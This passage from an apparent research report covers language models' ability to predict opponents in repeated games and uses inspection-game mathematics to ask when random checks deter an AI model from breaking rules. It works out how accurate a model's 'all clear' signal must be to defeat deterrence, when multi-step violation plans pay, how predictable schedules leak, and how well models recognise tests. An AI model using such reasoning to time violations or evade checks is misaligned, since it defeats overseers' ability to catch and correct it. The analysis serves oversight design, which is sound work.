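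Suppose the matcher knows that the opponent plays heads with probability $q$. The best reply is to choose the likelier side every time, which earns an average of $|2q - 1|$ points per round. If $q$ is 0.6, the matcher plays heads and earns an average of 0.2 points per round. But an opponent who notices that the matcher always plays heads will switch to tails and win every round. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither player has a reason to change strategy, both choose at random with equal probabilities. Even a matcher who knows the opponent's probabilities exactly then averages zero points per round.

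Prediction therefore helps only while the opponent departs from random play and hasn't noticed that someone is exploiting it. Secret random inspection relies on the same principle. Randomising is hard, though. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that language models struggle to answer according to required probabilities. In one version of matching pennies with unequal stakes, changing the framing made models much less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution. They tried instead to reason about the other player's thinking, with chaotic results. A good predictor can easily exploit a model with this weakness.

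### "I think that you think"

Game theorists sort reasoning about opponents into levels. A level-0 player follows a simple habit. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes the opponent is level 1 and does the same, and so on.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses a game in which the levels are easy to tell apart. Two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for picking exactly two less than the other, or 8 for picking exactly one less. The level-0 player picks 70. The best reply is 68, which earns 92 points, and the best reply to 68 is 66. Each further level lowers the choice by two, so picking 60 suggests a level-5 player.

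A player's choice in matching pennies reveals much less about their depth of reasoning. If the non-matcher plays heads by habit, a level-1 matcher plays heads, a level-2 non-matcher plays tails, a level-3 matcher plays tails, and a level-4 non-matcher plays heads again. An observer who sees the non-matcher play heads can't tell whether the choice comes from habit or level-4 reasoning.

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on four games with opponents from level 0 to level 9. When a description conveyed the opponent's level, the models generally reasoned to the right depth, well beyond the three or four levels that earlier experiments with people targeted. When the models had to work out the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, by different amounts in different games. Their mistakes came from reasoning to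 the wrong depth, and they rarely chose a bad reply to the move they expected.

### Winning, predicting and tracking beliefs

The opponents in those games had a fixed level and did not learn. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested models against opponents that learn, in a repeated game of hide-and-seek equivalent to matching pennies. The seeker wins a point by choosing the same one of two places as the hider, and loses a point otherwise. Each test consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds.

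The opponents were computer programs. Three followed simple rules, such as repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss. The other three formed beliefs about the model. ToM0 (for "theory of mind") estimates how often the model picks each place. ToM1 allows for the model making such estimates about it, and ToM2 adds one more level. Because the researchers ran the programs, they knew two numbers before every round: the probability that the opponent would pick a given place, and the opponent's own estimate of what the model would pick. They could therefore measure three things separately:

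- Payoff, the points the model won in live matches.
- Prediction, the gap between the model's forecast and the opponent's true probability. The researchers measured this on recorded matches, where a forecast couldn't affect what happened next.
- Belief tracking, the gap between what the opponent expected the model to do and what the model thought it expected.

A hider that thinks there is a 70% chance the model will look on the left will probably hide on the right. The 70% is the hider's belief about the model, and the model has to predict how likely the hider is to hide on the right.

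Larger models did not reliably win more. Against ToM2, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as the seeker and 11.1 as the hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. Flipping a coin would have averaged zero, so the programs were better than the models at predicting their opponent's moves.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-OSS-20B, playing as the hider, lost 1.6, 3.0 and 2.3 points per match at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Gemma 4 chose correctly in 48% of rounds with reasoning and 31% without it, but the two figures come from different software set-ups. Its results also depended heavily on the opponent. As the hider with reasoning on, it won 43.9 of a possible 50 points per match against the program that repeats winning choices and switches after losses, but lost 1.8 against ToM2.

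Training improved play without making the models good predictors. After training on examples of correct moves, Qwen2.5-7B went from losing 13.5 points per match to winning 2.3 as the seeker against ToM2. A version also trained to write out its reasoning played better in both roles too. But that version's forecasts on six short recorded matches had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always answering 50%.

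### What GPT-5.4 could and couldn't work out

Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find out which step fails. They first gave it an opponent's exact rules for updating its beliefs. It then computed the opponent's next probability to within 0.001 on 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic.

GPT-5.4 was not given the rules or the opponent's identity, so it had to rely on the record of play. Over 24 matches, its forecasts were off by about 25 percentage points. When it also had to state the opponent's belief, they were off by 24, a difference well within the margin of error. Its statements about that belief were off by about 16 points, more than the 11 points it would have been off by always answering 50%.

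The researchers then replaced GPT-5.4's own belief with the true one on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. Its typical forecast error fell from 21 points to 12, and the share of decisions on which it chose the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. Beliefs taken from other matches did not help in the same way, so the improvement came from the belief being correct and not just from having a number.

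This result is striking, but the 54 decisions come from only six matches, and the opponents in the recordings couldn't respond to GPT-5.4's choices. The belief also nearly gives away the answer, because a player who knows that the hider expects a search on the left needs only one more step to look on the right. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 takes that step reliably, but not that it could keep beating an opponent who could see its choices and respond.

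### Games in which models did better

Other studies report better results for models. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in two repeated games. In 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, GPT-5 earned more than people at every level. People did worse as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better.

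In the other game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and people played 150 rounds as the employee against a program that accounted for how its choices influenced them. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds and earned much less, but it caught up with people when prompted to predict the employer's choice before each move.

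*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and found the programs' patterns sooner. In a 2024 study, GPT-3.5 did no better than random play in a ten-round version.

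Some of the 15 programs looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered the next one, and all the players did worse against these. Against the two hardest, people won less often than random play would have, and Gemini and GPT-5.1 won only slightly more.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues had an AI system search for short computer programs that imitate each player. The best simple program for people counts how often the opponent plays each move. The one for Gemini counts how often each move follows another, and GPT-5.1's uses an even larger table. Gemini's table is similar to the transition tables that Bao and colleagues inferred in small transformers. None of these programs accounts for an opponent that is modelling the player in return. The programs describe the players' behaviour and may not match what happens inside the models, but they fit the results. More detailed counting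 beats an opponent with habits but gives little advantage over one that is also counting.

### Poker and memory

Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 20 sessions of 100 hands against one another. In half of the sessions, the players could keep notes between hands. They soon wrote descriptions of their opponents, then predictions such as how a player would act after checking, and eventually remarks about what an opponent thought of them. In up to 18% of hands, a player with notes bluffed because it expected a particular opponent to fold. Lin and Hou found no such bluffs and no modeling of opponents in the sessions without notes.

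Lin and Hou compared 56 of the players' descriptions of their opponents with how those opponents had played. The descriptions got the direction right in 55.4% of cases, not significantly better than chance. But the more emphatic descriptions tended to concern players who differed more from the rest of the table, so the notes contained some information. Players also changed their behaviour more after writing a description than players without notes did over similar periods, though one of the statistical tests for this was not significant.

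The method also explains part of the contrast between the two groups. The raters looked for opponent models in the memory files, and the players without memory were told not to create any files. All the players were the same AI model, too, so there may have been few stable differences between them to discover.

In *Poker Arena* (2026), which ran 50 tournaments between seven leading models, persistent memory improved some models' play and made others' worse. Similarly, in a small hide-and-seek experiment by Xie and colleagues, letting GPT-5.4 keep its own earlier reports had no consistent effect. One possible reason is that notes can preserve wrong impressions as easily as right ones.

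### Tests of newer models

Few studies have directly tested how well the stronger models released since GPT-5.4 predict an opponent who adapts. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) compares two of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in a range of games. GPT-5.6 Sol won 118 to 82 at poker and also did better at bargaining. Claude Opus 5 won most of the games of checkers, Four in a Row and two other board games, but lost all eight games of chess. Skill at looking ahead when the whole board is visible evidently doesn't guarantee skill against an opponent with hidden information.

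In the poker and bargaining games, and in the four board games that Opus won, the winner used roughly two to three times as many reasoning tokens per turn as the loser. This could mean that reasoning helps more than the hide-and-seek results suggest, or that each model reasons more in games it is good at.

We also can't tell from a head-to-head score whether the winner predicted its opponent or just played sounder poker. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed a tournament with this problem in mind. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands in blocks of 100. Within a block, the models see the full history, including both players' cards from every finished hand, so they have far more to learn from than ordinary poker players. Each sequence of cards is dealt twice, with the seats swapped the second time, which removes much of the luck. But the models in that tournament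 date from February 2026 or earlier.

### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Opponent | Length of play | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Learning programs of unknown type | 10 rounds (recorded) | Error against the true probability | Off by about 25 points |
| Sohail and colleagues, GPT-5 | Programs with a fixed level of reasoning | 40 rounds | Points won | Better than people |
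| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 | Programs with habits or pattern detectors | 300 rounds | Rounds won | Better than people, but close to random play against the two hardest programs |
| Lin and Hou, Claude Sonnet 4 | Copies of the same model | 100 hands | Content of notes | Elaborate notes, right 55% of the time |

The short matches probably explain part of the gap. GPT-5.4 made its forecasts on recorded matches of only ten rounds, so it never had more than nine earlier rounds to learn from. Even if an opponent had picked each place with a fixed probability near 50%, an estimate of that probability from nine rounds would typically be off by about 17 percentage points. But a predictor trained on other matches against the same kinds of opponent was off by only 14 points with the same observations, so the short records contained useful information that GPT-5.4 did not use.

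A longer record doesn't help every model. GPT-OSS-120B's win rate fell as its 300-round games went on. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside three open models and found a possible reason. Early in a game, the models' internal estimates of the opponent's type changed roughly as they should under probability theory. By round 10, the match between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too weakly to new evidence. In Llama 3.1, the opponent's first and latest moves were also much easier to read from the internal values than the moves in the middle.

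Another difference is that GPT-5.4 played its live hide-and-seek matches with reasoning switched off, whereas GPT-5 reasoned by default in Sohail and colleagues' games. When Xie and colleagues made GPT-5.4 write down the opponent's strategy and likely next move before choosing, its result against ToM2 improved by 9.0 points per match as the hider. Its improvement of 1.7 points as the seeker could have been due to chance. The same instruction lowered Qwen2.5-32B's result against the program that repeats wins by about 30 points per match.

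The choice of measure matters because a player in a two-choice game only needs to know which choice the opponent is more likely to make. Forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same move, so a player can win often even if its probabilities are inaccurate. When Sohail and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer before choosing, its payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less than half the time.

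The most consistently supported finding is that models do better against more predictable opponents. They do very well against fixed habits, and often better than people against programs that reason to a fixed depth. Their advantage shrinks towards zero against programs that track the player's patterns. Even those programs follow rules that a perfect predictor could exploit, so they are easier opponents than someone who deliberately randomises.

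### Repeated games with several models

Sometimes an opponent announces what it will do. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played games lasting ten rounds. In each round, every model planned privately, made a public announcement and then acted. The models then saw everyone's announcements and actions and rated how much they trusted one another.

Some models adapted quickly. In a game where each diner chooses a cheap or expensive meal and everyone splits the bill equally, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 broke all their announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second. In groups that mixed models from different companies, some treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

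A losing model that keeps ordering the cheap meal may never have learned to predict the others, or it may predict that they won't do the same and cooperate anyway. Shi and colleagues measured payoffs and trust, not forecasts, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

### Using information and inferring it

Most of this evidence fits Xie and colleagues' point that using information about an opponent is easier than inferring it from the opponent's behaviour. GPT-5.4 did well when given an opponent's rules or beliefs, but poorly when given only a record of the opponent's behaviour. Zhang and Sarkar's models showed the same pattern with levels of reasoning.

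Models don't always act on their predictions about an opponent, though. In Sobotka and colleagues' repeated games, the three open models had fairly accurate internal estimates of their opponents' strategies but often failed to use them. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by responding correctly to its own estimate. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but didn't consistently improve their results. Similarly, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B playing the seeker in hide-and-seek should have named the place where it had just predicted the hider would be, but it did so in only 39% of rounds. These models are smaller or older than GPT-5.4, so the weakness may fade as models improve.

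Models get better at inferring how an opponent will behave when they have practiced on similar opponents. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the programs' probabilities. Its typical error was 11 points when the prompt described the type of opponent and 23 points when it didn't. They then trained it further, leaving the description out of half the examples. On prompts without the description, its mean squared error was about a third lower than after the same amount of training with the description always included. In *TransAM*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) trained a small transformer to reconstruct what other agents were seeing and doing from one agent's own observations, and that agent then earned higher rewards than agents using earlier methods. Training took 10 million steps, against a set of opponents whose strategies never changed.

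Because of this distinction, how well a model could plan around an overseer would depend heavily on what it can read. A written inspection policy would serve as the supplied rules, while a log of past checks would leave the model to infer them. Practice would help only if it involved similar overseers. After training, Qwen2.5-7B nearly broke even as a hider against ToM2, one of the programs it had practised against, but it lost 14.7 points per match when hiding from GPT-5.4, which it had never faced.

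## How accurate a prediction of inspections must be to matter

An overseer can discourage violations without inspecting everything, as long as the model can't predict which tasks the overseer will inspect. How accurate would the model's predictions have to be before this stopped working? Game theorists began developing tools for such questions in the 1960s, for arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) worked out how an inspector with a limited number of inspections should spread them over a fixed period, or over a series of events such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

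Problems of this kind are now called inspection games. In the basic case, which Avenhaus and Krieger describe in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), an inspector with limited resources checks that another party, the inspectee, keeps to agreed rules that it may gain by breaking. The same mathematics covers tax audits, customs controls and ticket checks on trains. Inspection games differ from ordinary quality control, where faults and their timing are accidental.

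### When a violation doesn't pay

Let $G$ be what the inspectee gains from a violation that nobody notices, and $L$ what it loses if the inspector catches it, both compared with obeying the rules. The inspector checks with probability $q$, and a check catches a violation with probability $d$. The chance of getting caught is then $qd$, and the violation is worth on average

$$(1-qd)\,G - qd\,L.$$

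This is zero or less when

$$qd \ge \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

*Timely inspection and deterrence* counts a violation as deterred if the inspectee expects a lower payoff from breaking the rules than from keeping them. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties, and a special case for train tickets. A passenger has no reason to travel without a ticket once the share of passengers checked reaches the fare divided by the fine. If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, that share is 5%. In the notation above, a passenger who doesn't buy a ticket gains €3 if unchecked and loses €57 if checked, compared with buying one, and $3/(3+57)$ is also 5%.

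Measured in fares, $G = 1$ and $L = 19$. If inspectors overlook one violation in ten, $d$ is 0.9 and the required rate rises to $0.05/0.9$, or about 5.6%. The calculations below, which use these numbers, are illustrations made for this report, not results from the inspection literature. Nobody knows the corresponding values for an AI model.

### What an "all clear" signal changes

Suppose the inspectee has a source of information that sometimes gives an "all clear". It could be a timetable, a pattern in past checks or the output of a forecasting model. Its usefulness depends on the likelihood ratio

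$$r = \frac{P(\text{all clear} \mid \text{a check is coming})}{P(\text{all clear} \mid \text{no check is coming})}.$$

If the all clear appears before 20% of checks and before 80% of the occasions without a check, $r$ is 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the all clear multiplies the odds of a check by $r$:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = r \cdot \frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $q'$ is the chance of a check after the signal. To deter a violation even then, $q'$ has to be at least 5.6%, which means odds of 1 to 17. The odds before the signal therefore have to be $1/r$ times as high. With $r = 0.25$ they have to be 4 to 17, so the inspector must check 4 in 21 cases, or about 19%. With $r = 0.05$ the odds have to be 20 to 17, and the required rate is about 54%.

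The table gives the required rate for three sizes of loss, with $G = 1$ and $d = 0.9$.

| Likelihood ratio of the all clear | $L = 99$ | $L = 19$ | $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% | 19% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 54% | 85% |

An overseer can also start from an existing inspection rate and work out how accurate a signal that rate can withstand. Dividing the required odds by the actual odds gives the critical value of $r$. With $L = 19$, it is 0.53 for a rate of 10%, 0.24 for a rate of 20% and 0.06 for a rate of 50%. So if the overseer inspects one task in ten, a model needs only a weak signal, an all clear that is about half as likely before an inspection as at other times. If the overseer inspects every second task, the all clear has to be about 17 times less likely before an inspection.

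### Why a good benchmark score doesn't settle the matter

Forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench report an average over all questions. Deterrence depends only on the times when the forecast chance of inspection is lowest, so an average score can be a poor guide to whether inspections deter a model. The next table compares three signals when the overseer inspects 10% of tasks. Each Brier score is for a forecaster that converts the signal into the correct probability.

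| Signal | All clear before a check | All clear otherwise | $r$ | Brier score | Chance of a check after an all clear | Does a violation then pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always forecasts 10%) | – | – | 1 | 0.090 | 10% | No |
| Right four times in five | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.075 | 2.7% | Yes |
| Certain warning of some checks | 60% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.056 | 6.3% | No |
| Rare all clear | 1% | 4% | 0.25 | 0.090 | 2.7% | Yes |

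The signal that is right four times in five improves the Brier score only from 0.090 to 0.075, but it undoes deterrence. After an all clear, the chance of getting caught is $0.027 \times 0.9$, or 2.4%, less than half of the 5% needed to deter.

The signal with certain warnings has a much better Brier score than the other forecaster, but it is the less worrying of the two. It reveals 40% of the checks in advance and never raises a false alarm. When it gives no warning, though, the chance of a check is still 6.3%, which is high enough that a violation is not worthwhile.

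The rare all clear is the most awkward case for an overseer. Because it appears on fewer than 4% of tasks, it lowers the Brier score only from 0.0900 to 0.0898, a difference no realistic test could detect. Yet a model that carried out 100 tasks would still have about a 98% chance of getting at least one all clear. Someone who wants to travel free every day gains little from a signal that appears once a month, but a model looking for a single opportunity to break a rule could wait for it.

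A more useful test would take the tasks that a model rates least likely to be inspected and count how many the overseer inspected. This requires a fair amount of data, because if the true inspection rate among those tasks were 5.6%, a sample of 53 would still contain no inspections almost 5% of the time.

### Secret draws and limited budgets

If the overseer chooses tasks by a random draw that the model can't observe, any signal the model sees is as likely with an inspection as without one. Then $r = 1$, and better forecasting doesn't help the model, just as it doesn't help in matching pennies against an opponent who plays heads and tails at random. The model may still know the inspection rate, and must at least suspect it to be deterred. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. An overseer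 can publish that it inspects 6% of tasks and keep secret which ones.

Budgets make this harder, because an inspectee can count. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses a generalisation of Dresher's game in which the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods and the inspectee sees each visit. Take one visit in three months, with a gain of one point for an unnoticed violation and a loss of one point for a caught one. The inspector's best strategy is:

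1. Visit in the first month with probability 1/4.
2. If the visit is still unused, make it in the second month with probability 1/3.
3. If it is still unused, make it in the third month.

The three months therefore have overall probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. The inspector favours the last month because an early visit leaves the remaining months free. An inspectee who has seen the only visit has an all clear with $r = 0$ without needing any forecasting skill. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance, the inspectee follows the rules until the last visit, after which nothing deters it from breaking them.

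von Stengel also proves a result that helps an inspector who knows little about the inspectee. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained, the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or how many have already succeeded.

An overseer can avoid the counting problem by replacing the fixed quota with a separate random draw each month. With a one-in-three chance every month, visits still average one every three months, but past visits don't help predict the next one. The workload becomes uneven, though, with no visits in about 30% of three-month periods. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls this kind of plan "memoryless" and shows how scheduling software can approximate it with a fixed staff. In its example, five inspectors visit each site every five days on average, and the software rejects any plan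 in which the gaps between visits differ too much from the pattern of a memoryless process.

The best timing for inspections depends on the work being inspected. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle model an employee whose unobserved work can bring about breakthroughs or prevent breakdowns. Predictable inspections are best if the work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Stopping an AI model from breaking rules looks more like preventing breakdowns.

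### Several violations in a row

Some plans would require more than one violation. If each violation independently has a 5% chance of being caught, the probability that all $n$ go unnoticed is $0.95^n$, which is about 60% for 10 violations and 8% for 50.

Suppose a model gains from a plan only if every step goes unnoticed, and loses the same 19 units if it is caught at any step. The overseer then needs a 5% chance of catching it at some point in the plan. For ten steps that is about 0.5% per step, so inspecting 0.6% of tasks would be enough against a model that can't predict the inspections.

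A signal accurate enough to defeat deterrence for one violation may be too weak for several. With an inspection rate of 10% and $r = 0.25$, a model that waits for an all clear before every step has a 2.4% chance of getting caught at each one. The total chance is 4.8% for two steps, just under the 5% limit, and 7.1% for three, so a three-step plan isn't worthwhile. A ten-step plan would be worthwhile only if $r$ were below about 0.05.

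This argument is weaker if each violation brings its own reward. In von Stengel's game, the inspectee keeps its gains from earlier violations even if the inspector catches a later one, so it can stop while its total gain is still positive.

The formula $0.95^n$ also assumes that detections are independent. Suppose the checks catch 10% of violations in half of all months and none in the other half, perhaps because a reviewer is sometimes too busy to read the logs. The average is still 5%, but the chance that 50 violations within one month all go unnoticed is about 50% instead of 8%, because the checks catch nothing in the lax months. A steady low detection rate therefore protects an overseer against long plans much better than an erratic rate with the same average.

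### One check can reveal the others

Checks on different tasks at the same time are often linked as well. If a company has one reviewer and ten tasks running, each task has a 10% chance of being reviewed. But anyone who learns that the reviewer is looking at the first task knows that the other nine are not being watched. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) proves that limited resources make such links inevitable, because covering some targets means leaving others uncovered. It recommends schedules that are as random as the resources allow. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) found that a defender who randomises well but ignores partial leaks of the actual schedule can lose significantly.

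When restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles visit a hotel or food court, they often inspect several establishments on the same day, so all but the first can expect a visit. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) compared the results of 1,913 establishments on such days with their results on days when they were the only one inspected in their building. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious ones, when an establishment was inspected alone. Makofske regards these figures as lower bounds, since the first establishment inspected on a shared day also has no warning.

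The increase is modest, perhaps because an hour is too little time to repair much. An AI model could change its behaviour from one action to the next, so short notice might help it more. If several copies of a model work in parallel and can communicate, the overseer should also assume that inspecting one copy may alert the others.

### Checks made afterwards

An inspector can also examine records of past behaviour. Suppose a company keeps complete logs, closely reviews a random 6% of finished tasks and catches 90% of the violations in them. The chance of catching a given violation is then 5.4%, which satisfies the deterrence condition without any live checks. The model has to act before the company draws the sample, so it has nothing to observe and $r$ is 1. A violation therefore wouldn't be worthwhile even if the model could forecast the live checks perfectly.

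With live checks alone, the overseer would have to inspect 19% of tasks against a model that has a signal with $r = 0.25$, about three times as many as in the case above.

Avenhaus reaches a more extreme result in a model of nuclear or chemical plants. A thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to detect any violation. The inspectee gains more the longer a violation goes undetected, but receives a fixed penalty when it is found. If the penalty exceeds the gain from a full year, the inspectee complies even without inspections during the year. Interim visits are necessary only if the penalty is smaller than that gain, or if the inspector needs to find violations sooner.

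Both results require a complete record and a penalty that is still available when the review takes place. If a violation could end the overseer's ability to correct the model, $L$ would be zero for any later check, even one certain to find the evidence. Later checks also can't undo harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, aims to deter the diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection" (1972 guidelines, quoted by Avenhaus and Krieger), because finding out after someone has built a bomb is too late. For an AI system, later review seems best suited to violations that take many steps or do limited damage, while live checks have to cover irreversible actions.

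### How random inspections are in practice

Many inspection agencies fall far short of the ideal of $r = 1$. US nursing homes, for example, must receive an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that 74% of the inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. At most 26% therefore come in the first 40 weeks, although those weeks make up most of the time between inspections. A home that uses only a calendar, and treats "less than 40 weeks since the last visit" as an all clear, gets a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.4 at most. The true value is probably much lower, since the risk is close to zero for most of those weeks.

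Nursing homes respond to the timing of inspections. Gandhi and colleagues combined daily payroll records with patient assessments and found that care declined after an inspection and improved as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die in months when the risk of inspection was low. The researchers also plotted the timing of restaurant, mine, housing and drug-factory inspections, and in each case the time since the last inspection was highly informative about when the next would happen.

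They then built a model of the homes' behaviour to simulate other schedules. The current inspections save an estimated 886 lives a year compared with no inspections. Making their timing unpredictable, without adding any inspections, would save about 10% more lives, the same gain as doing 10% more inspections on the present schedule. But the regulator would have about 2.7% less information about the homes in an average week, because some would go a long time without a visit.

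A gain of 10% is far smaller than the calculation with $r = 0.25$ would suggest. In that calculation, the signal more than tripled the required inspection rate. The difference is probably partly because the homes adjust their effort gradually, whereas the inspectee in the simple model switches from full compliance to violation at a sharp threshold. Effort also has lasting effects in Gandhi and colleagues' model, so every inspection partly checks a home's earlier effort, and a home that neglects its patients today may still do worse at an inspection some weeks later.

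*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports a field experiment run with Chile's national fisheries service in 70 municipalities during a September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. The researchers randomly varied how often and how predictably officials visited the markets, and sent people posing as shoppers to check whether vendors were still selling the fish. Visits on a predictable schedule were ineffective, but less frequent, unpredictable visits reduced sales substantially.

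More frequent visits backfired, apparently because vendors learned the officials' routines faster. Vendors also learned to hide the fish, which made each visit less likely to detect it. The formulas above treat the inspection rate, the detection rate and the quality of the inspectee's forecast as separate quantities, but in Chile raising the inspection rate lowered the detection rate and improved the vendors' forecasts. An overseer who responds to a good predictor by inspecting more may likewise give it data that improves its predictions, unless the extra inspections are random and vary in what they examine.

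Polluters can know exactly which days some air monitors will be off. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), which audits the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes monitors that operate on a known schedule of one day in three, six or twelve. Using satellite data, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that air was significantly worse on the unmonitored days of the six-day schedule, especially during high-pollution periods, when a city was at high risk of breaking the limits.

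Even when inspections are perfectly predictable, not everyone takes advantage. According to an official interviewed in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), 35.7% of the intermittently monitored sites had worse air quality on average on days when their monitors were offline. At sites monitored one day in three, fine-particle pollution was 9% higher on offline days. It was also 4% higher when daily monitors were offline, so some of the difference may have causes other than strategy.

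*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule also gives companies that build AI time to prepare for outside evaluators, for example by curating documents. It considers unannounced spot checks among the alternatives.

### Unknown payoffs and attitudes to risk

Avenhaus and Krieger separate technical parameters, such as detection probabilities, from "political parameters", the inspectee's gains and losses. Inspectors can often work out the best timing of their visits from the technical parameters alone. They also need the political ones to know whether the visits deter the inspectee. An AI company could estimate $d$ by planting known violations and counting how many its reviewers catch. But $G$ and $L$ depend on the model's goals, if it has any.

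This uncertainty can matter as much as the model's forecasting ability. In the first table, reducing the loss from 19 to 4 raises the required inspection rate slightly more than introducing a signal with $r = 0.25$ does. If the loss is less than a ninth of the gain, no inspection rate is high enough, because even a rate of 100% misses one violation in ten. A model that expected its developer to replace it next month anyway might have very little to lose.

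False alarms also reduce the effective loss. As Avenhaus explains, an inspectee that might be punished for a violation it didn't commit has less reason to comply. The effect is small in the running example. If one check in ten wrongly condemned an innocent model and the penalty were the same, the required rate would rise from 5.6% to 6.2%. The effect grows if the overseer makes the checks more sensitive and accepts many more false alarms.

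The calculations also assume an inspectee that weighs expected gains against expected losses. A more cautious one is easier to deter. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might wait until they are "extremely confident" of not getting caught. If that means a chance of getting caught of at most one in a thousand, a model facing a 10% inspection rate would need an all clear with $r$ of about 0.01, whereas 0.53 is enough for an agent that weighs expected gains and losses. Almost any randomness left in the checks would prevent the cautious model from getting such a signal.

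Deterrence also depends on what the inspectee believes. The models that overestimated rare disasters in simulated cities might overestimate rare inspections too, and comply when a violation would have benefited them. A model might also trust a signal that doesn't predict inspections, and break the rules despite secret random checks. The checks would fail to deter it, but at a rate of 10% they would still catch 9% of its violations.

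## What current models show of recognising observation

The accuracy of a model's signal was an assumption in the inspection calculation. How accurate that signal could be for current models depends on three abilities: telling a test from real use, knowing what an overseer can see, and predicting when a check will come. For example, a model tidying a company's files might notice that the company looks invented, work out that a program reads every command the model runs, and estimate the chance that an engineer will go through its logs that night.

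Researchers have repeatedly measured how well models recognise tests. There is less evidence on whether models know what an overseer can see, and most of it is indirect. There is almost no evidence on whether they can predict when checks will happen.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is in a test or in real use. Researchers look for it in what the model writes while it works, its answers when asked whether it is being tested, and its internal activations.

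The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its chain of thought, but this gives only a lower bound on how often it does. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, although they don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of them. Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it recognises. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied "metagaming", or reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. In one test, the share of runs in which OpenAI's o3 did this fell from 54.9% late in its capability training to 2.7% at release. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about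 it.

Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest.

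If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 means classifying about 81% of tests and 81% of real uses correctly. A verdict of "real use" would then be about a quarter as likely in a test as in real use, which is roughly the likelihood ratio at which deterrence failed in the inspection calculation. But this applies only to planted tests, because correctly identifying real use does not show whether somebody will review that work.

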